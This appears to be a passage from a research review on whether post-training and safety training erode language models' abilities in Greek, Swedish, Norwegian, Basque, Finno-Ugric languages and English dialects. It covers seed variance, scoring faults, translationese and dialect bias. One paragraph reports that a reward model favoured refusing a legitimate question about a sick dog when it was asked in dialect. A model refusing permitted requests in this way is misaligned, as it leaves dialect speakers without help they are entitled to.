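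The developer usually doesn't know in advance which language to check, and ten separate tests give ten chances of a false alarm. Making each test ten times stricter solves this and still leaves about a 61% chance of finding the loss. Kübler and colleagues propose a related method for a loss that affects only one of many tests. They take the test with the most striking fall and calculate how often chance alone would produce one as striking somewhere in the set. They recommend pooling all the items when a loss is likely to be spread evenly. There is little reason to expect an even spread from safety training done mostly in English, so the results for each language should come first.

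### Training the same model more than once

The calculations so far account for chance in the choice of questions. Chance also affects training, because the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights depend on a random number called the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured how much the seed matters in Greek. They trained four models, from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, to reason in Greek when asked a question in Greek, instead of relying mainly on English. They used about 118,000 training examples, half of which contained written-out reasoning.

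The study examined reasoning training, not safety training, and Greek has much better resources than Hausa or Khmer. Both researchers work for the company that releases the trained models, so they have a reason to find that the training did no harm. But they describe their measurement errors in unusual detail, and most of those errors could easily happen in a study of safety training.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions:

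| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The three runs' averages spread over 7.7 points. Every difference Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen between single runs of different training recipes was smaller than that, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but the researchers' 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the runs nearly agree, so perhaps training usually goes well and occasionally goes badly.

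If 4.4 is about right, detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. By the same formula, a difference of two points would take about 100.

A developer who claims that its released model lost nothing only has to compare that model with the version before safety training, because users will get only that model. A researcher who claims that a training method causes no loss needs several runs with different seeds, because the researcher is predicting what will happen when other people use the method. One run gives a single observation of the method's effect, however many questions the model answers. Krishnamachari warns against treating measurements from one run as independent experiments and recommends at least ten seeds.

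It is also wrong to dismiss a loss because it is smaller than the variation between seeds. On the full Greek reasoning test of 5,156 questions, the released Qwen model scored 73.7%, down from 80.6% before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't treat this fall as an effect of the recipe, because it is within the 7.7-point range between seeds. They write in their abstract that on accuracy tests "almost nothing happens". But all four released models scored lower than their originals in each of mathematics, common sense and logic. Unlucky seeds are unlikely to explain that pattern, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't set a margin within which a fall would count as no loss.

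The same training had a large effect on the language of the reasoning. Before training, Qwen reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 Greek questions. Afterwards, the four released models did so about 98% of the time, regardless of the seed.

### When the scoring causes the change

Much of the fall in the Greek scores probably comes from how the models formatted their answers. The prompts asked for the answer on a separate final line, and the released Qwen model left this line out of 24% of its answers. Its mathematics score fell from 92.9% to 83.3%. Among answers that included the line, accuracy was 96.0% before training and 95.8% after. The two figures don't cover exactly the same problems, and the model may have skipped the line more often on hard ones, but most of the apparent loss in mathematics seems to come from leaving out the line.

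The apparent loss in common sense depended on the answer format. All 12 trained versions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested scored lower at first, by about three points. But when the researchers asked the models the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the trained models came out 1.7 points ahead. Three hundred questions are too few to establish a gain of that size, but the loss had disappeared. The 12 repetitions hadn't exposed the problem because they all used the same format. The researchers conclude that the models never lost the ability. Users who ask for a full explanation may still get more wrong answers than before.

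No single answer format suits every test. Asking the original model for only a letter on the logic questions lowered its score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

An early version of the scoring program took the last option mentioned in an answer as the model's choice, so a model that chose correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the mark. On one test, this fault gave a trained model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

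The program also misread Greek numbers. Greek uses full stops and commas in numbers the opposite way from English, so 17.500 means seventeen and a half thousand and 3,5 means three and a half. The program deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point. The released Qwen model wrote six answers with a Greek thousands mark, and the program marked five of them wrong although they were right. The program could also accept a wrong answer by reading 3,5 as 35.

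This error lowered the model's score by less than half a point on 1,100 problems, but it may not cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If safety training in English made a model switch to English number formats, its score would rise even though its Greek had become worse.

Scoring faults can shift a score by much more than the losses that developers are looking for. Singh raised one model's score on English arithmetic problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting answers from its solutions. Kübler and colleagues saw a compressed model's score drop from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran it.

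One loss in the Greek study is harder to attribute to answer format. The trained OpenAI model's average over nine multiple-choice tests in Greek fell from 61.2% to 58.0%. Among those tests, its score on translated exam questions fell by 10.1 points, while its score on HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test, rose by 9.2. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the lower average to trouble with answer formats, and a little extra training on the format did recover 4.1 points of an initial 7.3-point loss. But these tests use likelihood scoring, where the model writes nothing, so a missing final line can't directly explain the remaining 3.2 points.

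### When the test favours the trained model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found two faults in the questions. One was that 175 of the 450 items (38.9%) in their original logic test shared a run of 13 words with the training data, because both came from the same collection and nobody had checked that source. Removing these items changed models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so two versions of a model can gain very different amounts from the same leaked questions.

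The commercial language model that translated part of the mathematics test into Greek also wrote the reasoning in the mathematics part of the training data. No check for leaked questions would find this fault. People translated the other 250 problems. The table shows how Qwen scored on each set before training and after each of three versions of the training.

| Version of Qwen | Problems translated by people | Problems translated by machine |
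|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Trained on all the reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Trained on a subset of them | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Trained on reasoning, then on general examples too | 87.6% | 90.4% |

Only the original model scored lower on the machine-translated problems than on those translated by people. The two sets contain different problems, but if the machine-translated ones were just harder, every version should have scored lower on them. The trained versions had probably adapted to the translating model's style of Greek. With the machine-translated problems included, training seemed to raise the score by 0.6 points, but on the problems translated by people, the original scored 1.1 points higher.

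This is some evidence for the earlier suggestion that training on translated text can hide a loss on a translated test. A developer who uses one language model to translate both the safety examples and the test into Hausa could have the same problem. The 250 human-translated problems were enough to reveal a shift of this size.

Finally, Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested register and grammar, which their other tests didn't measure. They asked each model to write in a formal or informal register, and had a language model judge whether each answer used the requested register and whether its Greek was grammatical. The table gives the number of acceptable answers before and after training.

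| Model | Correct register, before | After | Grammatical, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45 of 46 | 42 of 46 | 41 of 58 | 42 of 58 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS | 38 of 45 | 39 of 46 | 32 of 57 | 40 of 58 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano | 40 of 46 | 44 of 45 | 13 of 58 | 27 of 57 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 | 37 of 46 | 43 of 46 | 12 of 58 | 29 of 58 |

The two NVIDIA models' large gains in grammar are unlikely to be chance, and they make sense after training on so much Greek. Safety training in English would not give a model that practice. The judge's marks also need checking. The judge initially accepted only 23 of the trained GPT-OSS model's answers as grammatical, because a software fault had left a stray marker at the start of the text. Qwen's fall from 45 to 42 in register may well be chance, but with only 46 requests the test can't rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points.

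## Whether fluency is lost without the scores showing it

Fluency is how much a text reads as if a native speaker wrote it, whether or not it is accurate. Exam questions and arithmetic problems don't measure fluency, so a model's Swedish could come to read like a poor translation without its scores falling.

Training after pretraining can damage fluency in two ways. First, for most languages nobody has written example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so developers translate them from English. Fine-tuning makes every word of those answers more probable, so the model learns the translator's phrasing along with the content. Second, if most of the examples are in English, the model may start to build its sentences on English patterns, or answer in English.

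Translationese is hard to catch because it is often grammatical. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "get well soon", whose direct Swedish translation sounds more like a command but would probably pass a grammar checker.

Developers also have a good reason to train on translations because it raises scores. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 rounds of fine-tuning on translated data for mathematics and for operating other software. Adding even one other language to the English examples improved results, including in English. Low-resource languages gained most from further additions, but scores on these two tasks don't depend on how natural the wording is.

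### Swedish idiom before and after training

Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, compared Swedish models before and after they learned to follow instructions from machine-translated examples. The tests consist of pairs of sentences, one better than the other. The model passes if it finds the better sentence more probable, which Kunz measured by perplexity:

$$\text{ppl}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

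Here *x* is a sentence of *N* word pieces, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each piece given the pieces before it. A lower perplexity means the sentence is more predictable to the model.

One set of pairs comes from a popular book about English-sounding Swedish. For "I enjoy drawing", the pair contrasts the literal *Jag njuter av att rita* with the more natural *Jag tycker om att rita*. Another set pairs real idioms with near misses, such as "comparing apples and oranges" instead of the Swedish "comparing apples and pears". The remaining tests use errors from learners' essays and sentences with a word missing or out of place. The table gives the percentage of pairs that two of the models each got right. Guessing would score 50%.

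| Test | Llama, 8 billion parameters: before | After | SmolLM, 135 million: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Swedish against translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 50.0 |
| Idioms | 94.1 | 88.9 | 81.8 | 68.4 |
| Learners' errors in word choice | 90.2 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 80.6 |
| Learners' other errors | 94.7 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Missing or swapped words | 98.6 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.9 |

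The larger model's grammar hardly changed, but it lost most of its preference for natural phrasing. A developer who tested only grammar would have reported no loss. The first row rests on only 134 pairs for this model, which got 110 right before training and 80 after, but that fall is too large for chance to explain. The model got 24 pairs wrong before training, so at most 24 could have changed from wrong to right. Even then, 54 would have changed from right to wrong, and 78 flips of a fair coin would split that unevenly less than once in a thousand tries.

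Better translation may not solve the problem. For the small model, Kunz told the translating model to phrase everything as naturally as possible in Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. The small model's preference for natural Swedish still fell to chance. Using fewer examples may not help much either, because the losses came early in training.

This is likelihood scoring, which detects the damage because the two options differ in how natural they sound. But it only compares given sentences, so it doesn't directly measure how well the model writes. The study also has no model trained on instructions written by Swedes, so it can't show that translation alone caused the damage. Kunz suggests that the style of the example answers may also have contributed, because they are formal and technical while idiomatic Swedish is closer to speech. Training on such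 answers might make a model's Swedish stiffer, even if native speakers had written them.

### What Norwegian readers preferred

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), a study of Norwegian, avoids both problems because native speakers read the models' output and two of the models differ mainly in whether they were trained on translated answers. The study compares three models derived from Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. The first two start from NorMistral, a version with extra pretraining on Norwegian text. Both were then trained on the same 1,000 English conversations so that they could answer requests at all.

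After that, one model learned from about 10,000 example answers written by people in English and translated into Norwegian by Tower-Plus, a large translation model. The other received the same translated requests without the answers, wrote its own, and learned from the scores an automatic judge gave them. The third model, which was also the judge, was Mistral Nemo as its developer released it, after training for many languages but mainly for English.

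Five native speakers compared the models' answers to 100 requests from a Norwegian dataset. Each request gave three pairs of answers, 300 in all. The readers had to ignore accuracy and decide which answer was more fluent, or call them equal. The model that more readers preferred won the pair, and a tie counted as half a win. The table gives the percentage of wins for the model in each row.

| Model | Average | Against own answers | Against translated answers | Against Mistral Nemo |
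|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own answers | 79.7 | – | 67.5 | 91.8 |
| Trained on translated answers | 60.0 | 32.5 | – | 87.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 10.3 | 8.2 | 12.5 | – |

The averages make the model trained on translations look better than it did in the most important comparison. Its 60.0% comes largely from beating Mistral Nemo. Against the model that started from the same place and answered the same requests, it scored 32.5%. About a third of those pairs were ties, so if a tie counts as half a win, it won roughly 16 of the 100, lost 51 and tied the rest. Both models wrote good Norwegian, but the one trained on translations occasionally used phrasing that sounded foreign. In one answer it described the Eurovision Song Contest as happening *på en natt i mai*, copying the English "on a night in May", where a Norwegian would leave out the *på*.

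Mistral Nemo's 10.3% shows very little about the effect of its instruction training, because the other two models had been trained on far more Norwegian and nobody measured Mistral Nemo's fluency before its instruction training.

### Why a model's own answers protect its fluency

In each round, the model writes eight answers to a request and the judge marks each one out of ten. The training depends on how an answer's mark compares with the others:

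$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r* stands for the marks, and *Â* sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer *i*. If there were only four answers, with marks of 8, 6, 6 and 4, their values of *Â* would be about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training would make the first answer more probable and the last one less probable, and leave the middle two alone.

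The model receives only a number from the judge, so it is never given Mistral Nemo's clumsy Norwegian to copy. Training raises the probability only of sentences the model wrote itself. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also protects its Norwegian directly, because these requests are in Norwegian.

The method preserves fluency but doesn't teach it. NorMistral already wrote well after its extra pretraining. If a model writes broken Khmer, all eight answers to choose from would be broken, and a judge that ignores fluency would not train the model to write more fluently.

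### Fluency and comprehension come apart

Having people read every variation would have cost too much, so Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency score. They took NorMistral and trained it to give a text a single number, using pairs in which one text was better than the other. For each pair, the training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}}\big)$$

where σ converts the difference between the two numbers into a probability. The result is small when the better text gets a clearly higher number. Some pairs came from learners' essays, with each faulty sentence set against its correction. For the others, the researchers had software translate good Norwegian sentences into English and back, and treated the originals as better. The essays teach the score about grammar, and the round trips teach it about translationese.

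Where the readers had agreed on a preference, the score matched it in 85.5% of cases. Individual readers matched the consensus in 83.2%, excluding ties. But most of those clear preferences must have come from pairs that included Mistral Nemo, whose Norwegian was easy to fault, so the score's agreement could be lower on subtler pairs. The score may also favour the style of NorMistral, the model it is based on. Still, it ranked the three models in the same order as the readers did, at 92.2%, 85.7% and 65.3%.

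The researchers then trained models with eight judges and tested the judges themselves. Comprehension is accuracy on questions about Norwegian passages. The writing column shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, as an automatic judge, preferred a model's rewrites and summaries to those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Comprehension | Fluency | Writing tasks | Fluency of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
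| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 75.2 | 92.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 43.2 | 59.9 | 93.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.9 | 20.2 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 57.7 | 93.5 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 70.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 43.5 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 29.7 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 50.0 | 92.9 |

Qwen 2.5 72B scored slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B on Norwegian comprehension (92.0 against 90.7) but much lower on fluency (50.7 against 84.2). Across all eight judges, comprehension and fluency are almost uncorrelated. Qwen 2.5 72B also did best on the writing tasks, so an automatic judge can give high marks to poor Norwegian even when it grades written answers. These results compare different models rather than one model before and after training, but they show that a good comprehension score is no evidence of fluent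 writing.

The last column supports the explanation of why it is safe to train a model on its own answers. The judges' fluency ranges from 39.0 to 84.2, but the fluency of the models they trained stays between 92.1 and 94.2.

### How little translated text it takes

Samuel and colleagues also changed the 1,000 English conversations used before the main training. When they translated these into Norwegian, the final model's fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0, even though all its later training used its own answers. The fall is larger than the range produced by changing the judge, so it is probably real. Fluency fell to 92.8 when the model went through the English conversations four times instead of once, which is within that range and may be chance.

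The quality of the translation also mattered. Models trained on answers from Tower-Plus scored 85.7 for fluency, while those trained on answers from four weaker translation systems scored between 68.2 and 82.4. Tower-Plus explicitly supports Norwegian, so a developer working in a language with worse translation should expect more damage than this study found.

None of this was safety training, although some safety training uses the same kind of data. The Hindi work described earlier used 40,000 translated examples, forty times the number that lowered the Norwegian model's score by three points. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), by Basque researchers, applies direct preference optimisation to translated pairs. That method might do less harm than fine-tuning, because it rewards the difference between a better and a worse answer, and if both are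 machine-translated, they share the same translationese. Nobody seems to have tested this. Safety training entirely in English uses no translated answers, so any damage it does to fluency must come from the influence of English.

### What Basque speakers noticed

Basque has about a thousandth as much text on the web as English. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained 17 models with eight billion parameters on different mixtures of plain Basque text, English instructions and Basque translations of those instructions. In two weeks, 1,680 members of the public wrote their own requests and recorded 12,890 preferences between pairs of the models' answers, judging the content and the quality of the Basque separately.

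The two models in each of four pairs differ only in whether the instructions were in English or in translated Basque. The table gives their average accuracy on 14 Basque tests and their language quality scores, where 1,000 is the average of all the models compared.

| Starting model and other training | Tests, English instructions | Tests, Basque instructions | Language, English instructions | Language, Basque instructions |
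|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base, with Basque text | 60.9 | 59.0 | 1027 | 1002 |
| Basque-pretrained Llama | 60.9 | 59.6 | 1014 | 991 |
| Basque-pretrained Llama, with more Basque text | 59.4 | 59.5 | 1026 | 994 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, with Basque text | 64.2 | 63.7 | 1036 | 1034 |

In the first three rows, people judged the Basque to be worse when the model had learned from Basque instructions, probably because those instructions were translations. The 90% intervals for the two language scores don't overlap in any of these rows. In the third row, the tests show no loss and the content scores differ by only five points, so people seem to have been reacting to the language itself. In the first two rows, the test scores fell as well, so a developer would have had some warning.

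The effect is small. By the paper's formula, a 32-point gap means people would prefer the better model's Basque about 52 times in 100, or 55 if the scores follow the usual chess-rating scale. The effect nearly disappears in the last row, where the starting model could already follow instructions.

Sainz and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about tests. Average scores on the Basque tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation above 0.80 even for language quality, and tests written in Basque matched people's rankings especially well. They suggest using such tests in place of people. But tests that rank models well can still understate the effect of a single change. In another comparison from the same study, adding English instructions to Llama 3.1 Instruct's training on Basque text raised its average test score by 1.5 points and its language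 score by 62, about twice the largest gap in the table.

### Languages with far less text

Swedish, Norwegian and even Basque have fluent pretrained models and enough speakers online to judge them. In *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages*, Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel (2024) adapted Llama 2 to Komi (about 160,000 speakers), Võro (about 100,000) and Livonian (about 30). They asked speakers to rate the adapted model's answers and those of GPT-3.5-turbo for helpfulness and naturalness.

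On a reading test in Võro, GPT-3.5-turbo and one of the adapted models both scored 45.7%. Yet speakers found the adapted models' writing more natural than GPT-3.5-turbo's in Võro, Livonian and especially Komi. The equal scores are weak evidence of equal comprehension, since each has a standard error of 4.4 points. The study also can't show whether translated instructions damaged the writing, because all three adapted models that speakers rated had been trained on 1,000 translated examples in each language, some of them poor translations.

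The damage in such languages may extend to grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that training after pretraining consistently weakens grammatical competence, especially in low-resource languages. But the larger model's grammar barely changed in Swedish, and some models' grammar improved in the Greek study. The most likely reason is that those models trained on a lot of Swedish or Greek text, most of it grammatical, while the usual training is mostly in English. If so, the Greek result is weak evidence of what safety training in English would do.

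The same paper reports that scores depend on the form of the test. When asked directly about grammar, Llama 3 scored 55% and Gemma 4 scored 84%, although their pretrained versions were about equally competent. Writing the instructions in the language being tested raised accuracy for low-resource languages. A low score in chat can therefore mean that the model didn't understand the question.

### Replies in the wrong language

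The influence of English is easiest to see when a model stops replying in the user's language. After training on 1,000 English conversations, the Norwegian model of Samuel and colleagues was likely to answer short requests in English. Asked to describe Eurovision (*Beskriv Eurovision*), it wrote four paragraphs of English. Its fluency score was 87.5% at that point and rose to about 93% after 50 rounds of training taught it to stay in Norwegian. It recovered quickly because the judge was instructed to give English replies at most two out of ten. In the RefusEU study, the smaller model stopped replying in French to most harmful French requests. Its training examples were refusals, and no judge was scoring the language of its replies.

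Purason and colleagues found a similar fault that multiple-choice tests would hardly reveal. One version of their model scored 41.9 for overlap with the reference translation when translating Võro into Estonian. Adding the translated instructions to its training cut this to 16.8, because the model often copied out the Võro sentence instead of translating it. Training on a further 250 translation examples in each direction raised the score to 45.3, so the model had not lost the ability to translate. Its accuracy at sorting Võro texts by topic stayed within a point of 86% throughout. Its reading test score fell by seven points and then recovered, but the test is too small for that to mean much.

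Models that reason before answering can also reason in the wrong language. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that released models often reach the right answer through visible English reasoning. Fine-tuning corrected the language, but the non-English reasoning then tended to loop without finishing. A test that marks only final answers would penalise the unfinished reasoning but not the English reasoning, so a model's score could fall just as it began to use the right language.

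A low score can also be mistaken for lost fluency. After the Greek training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the models questions in Greek and told them to reason in English. None complied fully, and the two NVIDIA models didn't comply at all. Yet all the models still reasoned in English when the questions were in English.

Counting replies in the wrong language before and after safety training is easy, because software can identify most languages. Closely related languages need some care. Mistral Nemo answered *Beskriv Eurovision* in Danish, which a program checking for Norwegian would count as an error, but the request is written the same way in both languages. Longer requests would avoid this ambiguity.

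## Whether register and dialect are lost

If someone writes to a chatbot in Moroccan Arabic, it may misinterpret the message. It may interpret the message correctly but be unable to write Moroccan Arabic, even when asked. Or it may be able to write Moroccan Arabic but reply in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in schools and news, unless asked for Moroccan Arabic. A fluency test would miss this last problem because the Modern Standard Arabic might be flawless.

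Separate tests are needed, before and after safety training, for whether a model understands a dialect, can write it and uses it unprompted. Most of the studies closest to this are about English. They examine post-training, which is everything a developer does after pretraining, and refusal training is at most one part of it.

### Understanding a dialect

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested understanding with transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player gives hints and the other has to name a secret word. The model reads each transcript up to the correct guess and has to supply the word. Before post-training, the models got between 5% and 8% right, with a gap of about one point between dialects. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. In one model, supervised fine-tuning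 raised accuracy by 29.3 points in American English, 20.3 in Nigerian and 15.2 in Indian. Preference optimisation had a much smaller effect.

Accuracy rose in all three dialects, so the model didn't lose capability in any of them. Fine-tuning may have revealed an existing difference in how well the model understands each dialect, rather than created a new one. A model that has only been pretrained is bad at following instructions, and when it scores 5% there is little room for a gap between dialects to appear.

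*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives some reason to think that dialect is lost. Nine models with no post-training all predicted African American English less well than Standard American English with the same meaning. Post-trained models also did worse on reasoning problems in the dialect. Rewriting the problems in African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while translating them or adding random misspellings and capitals lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. But Yang trained no models, so the study can't show how much of this gap comes from post-training.

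### Answering people in their own English

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much models use a dialect without being asked to. They wrote 287 everyday requests and used rule-based software to convert each one into six varieties: British, Australian, Appalachian and African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In one converted request, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies" and asks whether "y'all have any tips". Each request also had a version in Standard American English. The researchers sent the requests to ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training.

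They then measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. For each text they calculated a density, *D*, which is the share of places where a dialect feature could occur and does. They ignored any words the model had copied from the request. The convergence ratio compares the replies with the requests:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{D(\text{replies to dialect})-D(\text{replies to standard})}{D(\text{dialect requests})-D(\text{standard requests})}$$

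In an invented example, dialect features fill 40% of the possible places in the dialect requests and 2% in the standard ones, a difference of 0.38. In the replies they fill 3% and 1%, a difference of 0.02. The ratio is 0.02 divided by 0.38, or about 0.05, so the replies differ about a twentieth as much as the requests do. A ratio of 1 would mean the replies differ as much as the requests. For spelling and Singlish, where replies have too few possible places, the researchers counted features per 100 words instead.

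The table gives the ratios for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The base model, which has had no post-training, hasn't learned to chat, so the researchers presented the requests to it in several ways, including as a conversation transcript and in the chat format that the later versions use.

| What the request contained | Base model, transcript | Base model, chat format | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
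|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal style | 0.023 | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Singlish | 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| African American English, made by rule | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| African American English, real tweets | 0.003 | 0.150 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

British spelling gives the clearest result. The model's tendency to match it fell to about a third of its original level, whichever format the base model used.

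Kou and colleagues conclude that there was little matching of African American English to lose. The highest ratio for their rule-generated requests was 0.022, when the base model continued the user's text. But their results for 225 real tweets don't fit this conclusion well. In the chat format, the base model matched the tweets at a ratio of 0.150, and supervised fine-tuning removed nearly all of that. It's hard to say which figure is the right baseline, because a base model in an unfamiliar format may be continuing in the user's voice instead of answering.

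Preference optimisation is easier to assess because the chat format stays the same before and after it. This stage made models match informal style less in all ten families and British spelling less in nine.

The models kept some of their ability to write in dialect. When told that the user wrote in African American English and asked to reply in the same variety, OLMo-2-7B used the dialect's features at 0.567 times their rate in authentic text, compared with 0.009 times without that instruction. Two other models reached 0.588 and 0.411 with the instruction. For Singlish, the three models reached between 0.251 and 0.391.

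These figures suggest that post-training changed what the model writes by default more than what it can write, but they don't prove it, because the researchers measured the ability only after preference optimisation. If the base model could have used these features at 0.9 of their authentic rate, post-training would have removed more than a third of that ability. The figures also only count features, and a reply can contain many of them and still read like a poor imitation.

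Post-training doesn't have to remove every dialect. Kou and colleagues also tested five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The chatbots' ratios were at most 0.009 for African American English but ranged from 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin.

### Which varieties preference training favours

Kou and colleagues also looked for a bias that the replies themselves might not reveal. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how each training stage changed their probabilities:

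$$u(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y|x)-\log \pi_{\text{before}}(y|x)\big]$$

$$\text{bonus}=\big[u(x_d,y_d)-u(x_d,y_s)\big]-\big[u(x_s,y_d)-u(x_s,y_s)\big]$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is a reply and |*y*| is the reply's length in word pieces. The subscripts *d* and *s* stand for dialect and standard. A negative bonus means training favoured the matching reply less for a dialect user than for a user of Standard English. After preference optimisation, OLMo-2-7B's bonus was −0.018 for African American English, or about 2% less probability per word piece. For British spelling it was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

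The researchers report that preference optimisation favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. The count is adjusted for each reply's length and its probability before preference optimisation. Without the adjustment, the result holds in nine families and reverses in the largest OLMo-2 model. That model's training raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, and replies in dialect are unlikely. The adjustment is reasonable for testing whether the variety itself made a difference, but the unadjusted figure describes what training did to these replies.

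The researchers also added this analysis after registering their plans. Their planned analysis pointed the same way in nine families but was clearly different from zero in only two. They had predicted that the gap between matching prestigious and stigmatised varieties would grow most during preference optimisation, but it shrank. The comparison also sets spelling mostly against grammar and slang, so something other than prestige could explain the result. There is fairly good evidence for a bias but only weak evidence about its cause.

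### Dialect bias in reward models

The reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one possible source of such a bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. When they used rules to rewrite the requests and answers in African American English, the models' accuracy in picking the better answer fell by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

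Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in the Standard English version but preferred the answer that gave out the PIN in the dialect version. Another preferred a refusal to helpful answers about where to have a sick dog put down when the answers were in dialect. Safety training with such a model could make a chatbot less safe and less helpful for dialect speakers. These are selected examples, though, and Mire and colleagues did not train a chatbot with any of the reward models.

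All 17 reward models also scored Standard English answers higher than dialect ones, even when the request was in dialect. Clumsy rewriting may explain part of this, because speakers of the dialect had rated one of the two sets of rewriting rules as only moderately natural. On pairs of texts written by people, nine reward models scored African American English higher, six scored Standard English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, which reward models do not usually score.

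The later study by Yang makes a consistent bias look less likely. Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answers to reasoning problems posed in either Standard English or African American English. On average, the models scored answers to algorithm problems slightly higher when the problem was in Standard English, and answers to logic and planning problems slightly higher when it was in African American English. Only the problems were in dialect, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about answers in dialect.

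A reward model's bias may not carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Ryan and colleagues found a reward model that rated almost every other country below the United States, but the resulting chatbot didn't seem to show the same bias.

### Changes that ordinary tests miss

Kou and colleagues tried to reverse the standard default by training a small OLMo model on preference pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect without overdoing it. On features left out of this training, the convergence ratio was 0.176, compared with 0.002 for a control model. Yet the two models scored 60.6% and 60.5% on English arithmetic problems, so an ordinary benchmark may reveal little about dialect. Arithmetic scores would presumably also have stayed about the same if training had removed the dialect instead.

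The method isn't ready for general use. On Qwen3-8B it raised the ratio by only 0.017, and the small OLMo model still used some dialect when users asked for Standard English.

A test in dialect can still miss a change in how a model writes that dialect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three models on text from 18 varieties of English, fine-tuned versions of them for Australian, Indian or Northern British English, and then applied three methods of preference training. For the Llama version in Indian English, accuracy at judging the sentiment of a text was 81.5% before preference training and 81.0% to 82.6% after it, depending on the method.

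Two speakers of each variety read three answers, one from each method, and chose the most dialectal. The Indian and Northern British readers chose the answer from direct preference optimisation about half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. With only 50 judgements per variety, this is modest evidence that the methods changed the writing in ways the sentiment test did not detect.

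Painter and colleagues also found a problem with counting dialect features. One method, which directly rewarded the model for using features from a linguistic database, produced the highest automatic count in all three model families. Yet a judge model rated its answers the least dialectal in all three varieties. The convergence ratio also relies on counting features, so it may be a poor guide to how natural a reply sounds to a speaker of the dialect.

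### Formality and politeness

Register seems to shift towards the formal. After preference optimisation, OLMo-2-7B hardly matched the register of informal requests (0.009) but still matched that of formal ones (0.141). The change is therefore noticeable mainly to people who write casually, who get stiffer replies than they might expect. The Greek study described earlier also tested register, but with too few requests to detect a small loss.

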